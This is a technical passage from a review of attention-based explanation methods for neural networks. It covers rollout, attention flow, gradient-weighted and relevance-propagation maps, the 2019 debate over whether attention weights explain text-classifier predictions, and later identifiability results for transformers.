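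Attention flow treats the same entries as pipe capacities and computes the maximum that could flow from a final position back to one input token, given that whatever enters an intermediate position must leave it. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the route to token 2 through position 1 carries 0.4 and the route through position 2 carries 0.05, for a total flow of 0.45. The flow to token 1 is 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. The two flows add up to more than 1 because the method computes each maximum separately, so they aren't shares of a whole.

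Abnar and Zuidema state that the computation for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens grows with $d\,n^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow. This growth is a serious obstacle for images and long texts.

According to Eggen and colleagues, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flows are Shapley values and that raw attention weights cannot be. But a Shapley value divides the payoff of a particular game, and here the payoff comes from the graph of attention weights, not from the class score. The proof therefore doesn't show that attention flow faithfully explains the prediction.

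### How well rollout and flow match other scores

Abnar and Zuidema checked the maps by replacing each word in turn with a token for unknown words and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer, which is a leave-one-out score with a fill value. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation of these scores was 0.29 with the classification token's last-layer weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. When gradients replaced these scores, the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, respectively.

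Rollout is a large improvement over a last-layer map, but for this small model the raw weights of the first layer would have done almost as well, with a correlation of 0.69 with the removal scores. In that layer, each position still represents its own word, so there is no mixing to undo. Rollout's advantage also nearly disappeared on a pretrained model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, where the correlations with gradients over 100 examples were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

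In one case the maps helped to explain an error. The model predicted the wrong verb form after the opening "here the [plural noun] differ in that the female". Rollout and flow both gave a relatively high score to the plural noun, which is not the subject of that verb. Replacing it with a singular noun flipped the prediction. This replacement is stronger evidence than the maps, but the maps helped identify which word to replace.

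Abnar and Zuidema tested only models in which every token can attend to every other. They warn that in a decoder, both methods favour the start of the text, because early tokens are visible to more positions. Suppose each token in a three-token text divides its attention evenly among itself and the tokens before it. After two layers, rollout attributes 0.32 of the last token to the first and 0.24 to the second, although the last token attended to them equally in both layers. Rollout scores from a language model therefore need to be corrected for this bias before a high score on the opening words can be interpreted.

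### Rollout in deep models

Multiplying many attention matrices can also make the rows of the result similar. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analyse this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of the two rows that differ most. The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have no nonzero entries in the same column. In the two-layer example, the rows of the rollout matrix are (0.585, 0.415) and (0.375, 0.625), so the coefficient is 0.21, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 for the separate layers.

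Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token for each measurement. The coefficient of the rollout matrix, averaged over the test set, was 0.17 for 3 layers, 0.00076 for 11 and 0.0000015 for 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. In the deepest model, rollout assigned practically the same sources to every token, so a row of the matrix no longer showed which inputs its token had used.

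Between 3 and 20 layers, the coefficient fell by about half per layer. Rollout would produce that rate if all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, because only the identity matrix would then distinguish one row from another, and rollout by convention gives it a weight of one half. If that weight were 0.9, the same attention matrices would give a coefficient of about 0.12 after 20 layers. The speed of convergence may therefore depend more on rollout's formula than on the models.

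The convergence isn't mathematically guaranteed. Biccari and colleagues point out that the general bound multiplies one factor for each layer, and that this product need not approach zero even when every factor is below 1. Averaging over the test set could also hide differences between rows for a single person. The results concern models of tabular data, and similar measurements on vision and language models would show how far they apply there.

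The values in the shared row can still differ between measurements. They were clearly uneven in the trained models and almost uniform in models with random weights, so training had affected them. But this unevenness doesn't show that the highly ranked measurements mattered for the predictions. Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on the model's depth, but their rankings of all 72 measurements were almost unrelated. Biccari and colleagues present rollout as a description of how attention spreads information and say explicitly that it is not a faithful explanation. They note that the product of matrices omits value vectors, output matrices, normalisation and the small networks between attention steps.

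### Making the map depend on the class

Like the single attention maps for the husky and the flute, rollout doesn't depend on which class is being explained. It multiplies the same matrices for every class, so its row for the classification token is identical for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In the two-token example, the shares would be 0.585 and 0.415 both for explaining why the model chose "dog" and for explaining why it didn't choose "cat". Attention flow and the norm-based measure have the same limitation.

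The gradient of a class score with respect to each attention weight supplies the missing information. In the simplest case, a single attention step feeds directly into the class scores, and the score of class $c$ is $s_c = w_c \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $w_c$ is a learned vector for that class. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_j$ is $w_c \cdot v_j$, and multiplying it by $\alpha_j$ gives $\alpha_j\,(w_c \cdot v_j)$, which is exactly what position $j$ adds to the score.

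Suppose the three value vectors from the start of the section are (0.1, 0), (0, 2) and (–1, 0). The "dog" score is the first component of their weighted sum, and the "cat" score is the second.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of weighted vector | Added to "dog" | Added to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.090 | –0.090 | 0 |

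For both classes, token 1 ranks first in the attention map and token 2 ranks first by the norm-based measure. Only the last two columns show that token 2 has no effect on "dog" and that token 3 contributes negatively to it. Many methods then set negative values to zero, which would remove token 3 from the map.

In a network with many layers, the product only approximates the effect of setting a weight to zero. It estimates that effect from the slope at the weight's current value, so it can fail when the response is curved. Setting all the weights to zero would also put the network in a state that softmax cannot produce, since the weights must add up to 1.

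Eggen and colleagues measured how much gradients improve attention-based scores for BERT models fine-tuned to classify text. They scored tokens by the classification token's attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads, with and without multiplying the weights by positive gradients. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the output for the class fell. On short film-review excerpts, the average fall was 0.134 for weights alone, 0.227 for weights times gradients, and 0.070 for random scores. It was 0.219 for SHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of tokens. This is a good result for weights times gradients, because SHAP relies on masking, as the test does, and needs many runs of the model instead of one forward and one backward pass.

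Multiplying attention weights by gradients compared less favourably with SHAP on other datasets. On news articles, it raised the score from 0.087 to 0.144, but SHAP reached 0.163. On full-length film reviews, it beat SHAP in this test but did worse when Eggen and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens and checked how much of the original output remained.

The paper describes its best attention method as a Shapley value, but this doesn't change the scores. The payoff in the Shapley game is the sum of the tokens' scores, so each token contributes the same amount regardless of order, and its Shapley value equals its score. The improvement over attention comes from the gradient. Eggen and colleagues also multiply attention weights by a measure of sensitivity to concepts such as "striped". They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for deciding whether this improves on the sensitivity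 measure alone.

### Weighting and filtering the heads

Rollout averages all heads equally, so several uninformative heads can dilute an informative one. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) instead gives more weight to heads with larger gradients for the predicted class. Jo and colleagues tested this method on a large vision transformer and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first, the deletion score was 12.17 for rollout, 10.62 for their method and 10.09 for Grad-CAM. A lower score is better because it means the class probability fell faster. When they added pixels back instead, Grad-CAM did worse than both other methods.

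This change makes the map only partly specific to a class, because the class affects how much each head counts but not which positions stand out within a head. The formula also uses only the size of the gradients, not their sign, so a head that works strongly against the predicted class counts as much as one that strongly supports it.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, filter the heads instead. They compute a separate rollout matrix for each head. In each matrix, they set entries at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean to 1 and all others to 0. The final map is the sum of the filtered matrices, each multiplied by its largest entry before filtering. A class-specific version multiplies each attention matrix by its gradient before the rollout.

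The filter removes much of the noise from a rollout map, but it assumes that rare, strong values are informative. A token that attracts heavy attention whatever the image contains would also pass the filter. The separate rollouts link each head to the head with the same number in the next layer, but these heads have no special connection because each layer mixes its heads' outputs before passing them on.

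### Passing relevance back through the whole network

Weighted and filtered rollouts still describe only the attention part of the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers first developed for CNNs, starts from the score of one class and works backwards through every operation. At each step, it divides the relevance of a result among the quantities that produced it. If a unit's value of 5 is the sum of 4 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs receive 80% and 20% of its relevance.

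Some operations in transformers are harder to divide in this way. In the attention step, the network multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. If 6 is the product of 2 and 3, there is no obvious way to divide it between them. Softmax and normalisation cause similar difficulties. Chefer and colleagues published one of the main proposals in 2021. According to Ayyar and colleagues, it computes relevance scores, combines them with the gradients of the attention weights and then uses rollout to join the layers. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for matrix multiplication and other operations that earlier versions did not handle. It doesn't need rollout because it propagates relevance all the way to the input.

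Ayyar and colleagues compared these methods with their own on photographs of Mexican buildings. In the table, deletion measures how much class probability remains as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and insertion measures how much returns as they are restored. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Depends on class | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Sensitivity | Seconds per image |
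|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | no | 0.345 | 0.848 | 2.3 | 0.011 |
| Filtered rollout | no | 0.323 | 0.867 | 1.8 | 0.012 |
| Rollout with gradients | yes | 0.296 | 0.861 | 3.8 | 0.043 |
| Filtered rollout with gradients | yes | 0.282 | 0.878 | 3.6 | 0.030 |
| Chefer and colleagues | yes | 0.325 | 0.867 | 13.5 | 0.182 |
| AttnLRP | yes | 0.315 | 0.552 | 6.1 | 0.090 |

All the other methods beat rollout in the deletion test, but the two relevance methods did so by less than multiplying by gradients did. AttnLRP's low insertion score is hard to interpret, because it varied enormously between images and nothing similar happened on a second dataset of everyday scenes, where every method scored between 0.515 and 0.518. Deletion scores on that dataset also differed little, from 0.312 for AttnLRP to 0.325 for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

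AttnLRP scored higher on 5,000 ImageNet photographs than the class-specific method Ayyar and colleagues were promoting. They compared the effect of removing the most relevant parts first with the effect of removing the least relevant parts first, where a larger difference means a better ranking. AttnLRP scored 8.69, their own method 8.33 and a random map 0.02. AttnLRP's lead here is more convincing than their own method's lead on the buildings, because they had an interest in their own method doing well.

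Rollout's lower sensitivity doesn't simply count in its favour, because a map that never changed would have a perfect score, and rollout leaves out the part of the network that turns a vector into a class. If a small change to the image moves the prediction from one architectural style to another, a class-specific map should change too. A sensitivity of 13.5 is more worrying if the prediction stays the same, but the average sensitivity doesn't separate cases where the prediction changes from cases where it doesn't.

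## The dispute over attention as explanation in text classifiers

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction began in 2019, with models much simpler than a transformer. A typical model, such as the biography classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues, has an RNN followed by a single attention step, so the text can affect the prediction only through one weighted average. An attention map should therefore be more likely to explain this kind of model than to explain a transformer with 144 heads.

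### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They trained classifiers on seven two-class tasks. Two used film reviews, one with single sentences and the other with whole reviews. Others used tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, and news stories about business or world affairs. The last two used hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens, one to recognise diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anemia. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and judgements about pairs of sentences.

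For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.34 means the rankings agree on the order of 67% of pairs. The table gives the average tau for each class in six of the tasks. The right-hand column comes from a model without an RNN, in which each word's vector depends on that word alone.

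| Task | Attention and gradient, with RNN | Attention and leave-one-out, with RNN | Attention and gradient, without RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Full film reviews | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| World or business news | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.76 |
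| Diabetes | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Anemia | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.77, 0.77 |

With an RNN, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Those two measures agreed with each other more closely than with attention, by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

Tau can be low even when two methods agree on which words matter most. For example, only two words in a 20-word sentence might affect the prediction. If attention and leave-one-out scores both rank those two first, in the same order, and rank the other 18 at random, the expected tau is only 0.19. But noise among unimportant words would also lower the figures in the right-hand column, which range from 0.60 to 0.79. The RNN therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, because it mixes information between words before the attention step.

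In the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found these correlation experiments convincing and criticized the rest of the paper. Others have since questioned the correlations as well. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes how Neely and colleagues compared attention with five established explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, and Neely and colleagues concluded that methods shouldn't be judged by whether they agree.

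Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth, so a low correlation with leave-one-out scores doesn't prove that attention is wrong about everything. But it means that attention weights can't replace the direct test of deleting a word.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also argued that if the attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. To test this, they kept each word's vector fixed and changed only the weights. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, one word had a large weight but shuffling hardly changed the output.

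In another experiment, they searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.69, when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to that maximum.

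Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review that calls the film a waste of time. The classifier gave it a probability of 0.01 of being positive, and the attention map highlighted "waste". They found other attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and still produced a probability of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

This can happen because the final layer multiplies the averaged vector by learned numbers, so scoring each position's vector separately and then taking the weighted average of the scores gives the same result. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both score –4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, moving all the weight from one to the other leaves the prediction unchanged. An RNN can easily produce equal scores like these by carrying information from "waste" to other positions.

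The example shows that the prediction didn't depend on which word received the attention weight. "Waste" may still have mattered, because it remained in the review and the vector at "was" may have contained information about it. Deleting "waste" and running the classifier again would test its importance directly.

Discharge summaries that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when those words receive less attention. For patients without diabetes, the search again found very different weights that gave the same answer. This could be because the classifier recognises those cases by the absence of such words, so no particular word needs a high weight.

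A trained component computes attention weights from the text, and the rest of the model learned to work with that component. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace bypassed it and searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so there may be no trained model that would produce the weights they found. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the original attention component may be unlikely to produce these weights.

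This objection counts against treating the alternative map as an equally good explanation of the original model. It has less force against the shuffling result, which concerns whether the output depends on the weights. Researchers often test this dependence by changing one component and holding the others fixed. In many cases shuffling left the output the same, so there was no change to attribute to the unusual weights.

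Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false. For example, if a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", one map could highlight "dreadful" and another "awful", and both would identify a good reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several explanations, but they would want a map to show all of them.

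Wiegreffe and Pinter also find it unsurprising that different attention weights can give the same prediction, because a two-class prediction is a single number, while an average full-length review has 179 weights. But this flexibility is a problem for anyone reading the map, because if most of the weights can change without affecting the prediction, most of the pattern in the map is irrelevant to it.

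### Training a model to have a different map

To answer their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while giving weight to different words than it did. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

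On full film reviews, one of these models scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.014, but the average divergence between their attention weights was 0.405. The diabetes, anemia and film-sentence classifiers also had counterparts with similar predictions and clearly different weights. These models are stronger evidence than weights found by a separate search for each text, because each model computes its own weights for any text.

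The trained models also showed that Jain and Wallace had overstated how freely the weights can change. In a positive film review, the separate search had moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, but the trained model still gave several words weights above 0.1. On the diabetes task, increasing the divergence to 0.646 reduced the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should make researchers cautious about using attention to find the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

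Attention weights can also vary even when no one tries to change them. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The weights for film-review sentences were surprisingly stable, but those for patients without diabetes varied a lot, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less remarkable than they first appear. This doesn't make the maps safer to use, because a map from one trained network is weak evidence about another, as with Chen and colleagues' occlusion maps.

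### Removing weights at the attention layer

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention step, whatever those vectors represent. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the final layer again. In the earlier example with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, removing the first would change the other two to 0.731 and 0.269. Without this rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer an input unlike those it was trained on.

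Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some classifiers weighted all the words in a text at once. Others were hierarchical, weighting the words within each sentence and then the sentences. They trained both designs with three types of encoder, the part of the model that mixes information between words or sentences before attention. One was an RNN, another used convolutions that covered only nearby positions, and the third did no mixing.

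Removing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a randomly chosen one, and most exceptions involved two weights of similar size. But removing the largest weight rarely changed the decision. In the hierarchical models with RNNs, the decision changed for only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, although these models typically weighted ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest this may be because several sentences can each be enough to identify, for example, a question as about sport. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem with redundant evidence.

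They therefore removed the vectors in descending order of attention weight until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they also ranked the vectors by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an RNN or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

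Serrano and Smith don't claim that the gradient ranking is the best possible. They don't need to, because any smaller decisive set shows that the attention ranking didn't give the smallest one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to editing weights applies here too, but with less force. Serrano and Smith edited the weights the same way for every ranking, so the editing alone doesn't explain why gradients did better.

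A more likely reason is that the size of a weight doesn't show which class the vector supports. Suppose a review praises a restaurant except for one strong complaint, and the classifier predicts five stars. The complaint could receive the largest weight, but removing it would only make the classifier more confident in five stars. The gradient would rank the complaint low. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further, which fits the arithmetic in the previous section.

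The encoder strongly affected how many vectors Serrano and Smith had to remove before the decision changed. In models that ran an RNN and then applied attention to all the words, they often had to remove a large share. Models with convolutions needed far fewer removals, and models that did not mix information between words needed fewer still. In the models without mixing, attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better, although the product of the two often did better than attention alone.

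Together with the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found without an RNN, this is good evidence that RNNs spread the information behind a decision over many positions. However, in the models that weighted all the words at once, the versions without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with an RNN. Bibal and colleagues describe two approaches that keep the RNN. Mohankumar and colleagues trained RNNs to produce more varied vectors, and Tutek and Šnajder trained them to keep each vector closely linked to its own word. Both teams reported that the attention weights became more faithful.

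### Whether the weights hold useful information

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training the same models with equal weights on every word. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on world and business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. It fell more on full film reviews, from 0.902 to 0.879, and on anemia, from 0.938 to 0.899. The largest drop was on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. On film-review sentences, the score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822, which they considered a borderline case.

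Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both news datasets from their later experiments because a model that barely needs attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. This removes the weakest correlations in the earlier table, those for baseball and hockey posts, but the correlations with gradients on the four remaining datasets were still only 0.34 to 0.47. A news classifier would also do almost as well with equal attention weights as with learned ones, which gives its users another reason not to rely on its attention map.

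To test whether the learned weights contain useful information, they then built a simpler model that processes each word separately, without access to its neighbours, and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. If the RNN classifier had learned which words are informative, its weights should help the simpler model. The table compares four sources of weights, the last of which is a model trained to imitate the RNN classifier's predictions while using different attention. All figures are F1 scores.

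| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the RNN classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the weights from the RNN classifier were more useful to the simpler model than equal weights or its own learned weights. On three of them, the imitating model's weights were much less useful than the RNN classifier's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the relationship between words and predictions that other weights can't easily reproduce.

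The anemia result doesn't fit this conclusion, because quite different weights were just as useful to the simpler model. It scored 0.932 with the imitating model's weights and 0.931 with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most cases in this dataset are positive and probably contain a few telling words, and that the imitating model's weights were closer to the original ones than on the other datasets. But the average divergence was still 0.576 out of a maximum of 0.69, compared with 0.615 to 0.646 on the other datasets. That modest difference is a weak explanation for such a different result.

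The results for full film reviews also support a less favourable reading of attention. The imitating model scored 0.905, while the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the same weights. The RNN must have made the difference, since it could move information from useful words to the positions that received the weight. The imitating model's attention map would mostly highlight uninformative words, even though its predictions were as accurate as the original model's. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary training tends to put weight on useful words, but it also shows that an RNN classifier can work well when the weight is elsewhere.

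### Weights that carry the answer

In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) identify another way attention weights can fail to measure importance. The attention component often has access to the whole text, so it can predict the label and encode it in the choice of which words to highlight. In their extreme example, it highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one. Later layers can then predict the label from the position of the highlighted word, regardless of its meaning. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

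The demonstration used film reviews, each with the same four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which carried no information about the film. The attention component had access to the whole review but could give weight only to the first five words and the four added tokens. The model then combined the weighted vectors, either by adding them up or with another neural network, and predicted whether the review was positive.

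With simple addition, the model put 68.0% of the weight on "A" for positive reviews. For negative reviews, it put 93.5% of the weight on the added tokens, almost all of it on "B", "C" and "D". The added tokens were the same in every review, but which ones the model attended to revealed the label. Bai and colleagues think the model used "A" for positive reviews because the word vector for "A" happened to be slightly closer to that of "good" than "bad". With a neural network after the attention step, the added tokens received 85.2% of the weight for negative reviews but only 17.0% for positive ones.

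The experiment shows that shortcuts can occur but not how common they are in ordinary classifiers. The first five words of a review often give little indication of the reviewer's opinion, so the design made the added tokens unusually useful to the model. The percentages also come from the training reviews, because Bai and colleagues wanted to show how the model fitted its data.

Their simplest remedy is to train the later layers with random attention weights, which contain no information about the label, then freeze those layers and train only the attention component. With simple addition, this reduced the share of weight on the added tokens from 68.3% to 6.9% for positive reviews and from 93.5% to 20.6% for negative ones. Another remedy gives cases less influence during training if their weights make the label easy to guess, and it reduced both shares to less than 7%. But when a neural network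 followed the attention step, the share for positive reviews rose slightly, from 17.0% to 20.5%.

Bai and colleagues also applied both remedies to a system that selects ten words from a film review to explain another classifier's prediction. When the system was given the prediction in advance, its selected words led the classifier to the same answer only 48.8% of the time. Random-weight training raised this to 97.1%, and the other remedy to 94.3%. But on images of the digits 3 and 8, random-weight training reduced the figure from 94.9% to 66.3%, perhaps because random sets of pixels rarely carry much information about a digit. A high score shows that the selected parts are enough to reproduce the answer, but not that the classifier relied on them in the complete input.

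Shortcuts also complicate Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with the simpler model. The RNN classifier computed its weights after processing the whole text, including for texts in the test set. If the weights fell on different words depending on the label it would predict, the simpler model could have learned to infer the label from them. Some of the simpler model's improvement may therefore have come from hints about the label rather than from the weights identifying informative words. Bai and colleagues did not test this, but training the simpler model on RNN weights with and without their remedies could.

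### What each side means by an explanation

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers expect an explanation only to give a plausible account of a decision. On that definition, finding several maps for the same decision doesn't count against any of them, and people have to judge whether each map is convincing. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that, for this purpose, it makes sense to check whether different weights give the same prediction, but they disagree with Jain and Wallace about how to do so.

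Bibal and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of plausibility and faithfulness. They report that Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a model's prediction, and that the judges agreed closely with one another. Their agreement suggests that people can assess plausibility consistently, but it is not evidence of what the model used. Pruthi et al. (2020) showed that attention can be low on words a model relies on, and that such maps misled people in a study.

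Bibal and colleagues also conclude that the answer may depend on the task. They report that Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the attention weights did much more damage in tasks that involve a second text, such as translation or comparing two sentences, than in classifying a single text. The weights also seemed to reflect importance in the tasks with a second text. This distinction is reasonable because a model can use a question or a second sentence to select the relevant words. But in Jain and Wallace's results, the correlations between attention and gradients were slightly lower for sentence pairs (0.31 to 0.33) than for single film-review sentences. The two teams used different models and tests, so the effect of the task remains uncertain.

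According to the survey, many papers in the debate rely on only one or two tasks, and their model designs and word vectors differ. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from comparing different systems. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

### Which arguments hold, and for which models

In an RNN classifier, an attention map is weak evidence about which words produced a particular prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that Jain and Wallace's alternative maps don't disprove the original one. But their own trained models also gave similar predictions with different maps, and Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion by removing attention weights rather than searching for alternative ones. The map may be more reliable when a few words are decisive, as in the positive diabetes cases. A user can't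 tell this from the map alone, and would have to delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again to check.

The case against attention is much weaker for a classifier that processes each word separately before the attention step. Each weight in such a classifier applies to a vector that represents a single word, and attention did better in both the correlations and the removal tests. Readers still need gradients to tell whether a word counted for or against the predicted class.

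Wiegreffe and Pinter's strongest evidence concerns what the weights contain on average over a dataset. This is closer to how De-Arteaga and colleagues used attention, since they totalled each word's weights over many biographies. The high totals for "women" and "husband" are a good reason to investigate those words. A word with a low total could still have influenced the predictions, because the RNN could have passed its information to positions that received more weight.

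None of the three 2019 studies tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace obtained similar results when they replaced additive attention with the dot-product formula that transformers use, but their models still applied attention only once, after an encoder, with a single set of weights.

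## Testing attention inside transformers

The recurrent classifiers in the 2019 dispute applied attention once and predicted directly from the result. A transformer applies attention in every layer, through several heads at a time, and adds the result to each position's existing vector. It isn't obvious whether these differences make the attention weights more or less informative. Some researchers have studied mathematically whether other weights could produce the same output. Others have removed heads or suppressed attention to particular tokens and measured how the output changed.

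### Why different weights can give the same output

Jain and Wallace had to search for alternative attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues showed in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that such weights must exist in a transformer once the text is long enough.

Take the $n$ weights that one token gives in one head, and write them as a row $\alpha$. Let $t_j$ be the vector that position $j$ would contribute if it had all the weight, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $T$. The head's output for the token is

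$$y = \alpha T = \sum_j \alpha_j t_j .$$

Each $t_j$ comes from a value vector with $d_v$ components, so the rows of $T$ span at most $d_v$ dimensions. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, there are at least $n - d_v$ independent row vectors $\delta$ for which $\delta T = 0$, and adding any of them to $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. The new weights must also add up to 1, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent choices of $\delta$. The weights can't be negative either, but softmax weights are always above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of $\delta$ keeps them positive.

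Each attention head in BERT has value vectors with 64 components. For a text of 128 tokens, a token's attention weights could therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

The smallest example has three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first attention map gives the second token the most weight, while the other gives it the least.

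However, the two sets of weights can produce different outputs when the input changes. If the second token's value rose from 2 to 3 and the weights stayed the same, the output would rise by 0.6 with the first set and by 0.2 with the second. The proof therefore shows that nobody can work out the weights from the output, and that this prediction didn't require these particular weights. It doesn't show that the weights are irrelevant to how the head would respond to a different input.

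Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call what remains effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts got longer. But sets of weights that produce the same output also have the same effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets give effective attention of about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which ranks the third token first, although neither set gives that token a higher weight than both of the others. These values add up to only 0.86, so they aren't shares of a whole.

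Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to repair this with a version whose weights sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, which would make them easier to interpret. The proof must contain a mistake, because weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on the same three tokens become about 0.76, 0.33 and –0.09 under their method.

A better objection to Brunner and colleagues is that a head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a head's weights are limited because it computes them from queries and keys. With 64-component queries and keys, the matrix of scores before softmax has a rank of at most 64. They trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and, for reviews of 66 to 128 tokens,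 constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices per review that gave the same output. All of these matrices would have needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

This is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the alternative weights from 2019 might not belong to any trained model. It makes alternatives harder to find but doesn't rule them out, since Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed theirs at random and a random matrix is unlikely to have a low rank. They conclude that attention weights are unique more often than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but not always.

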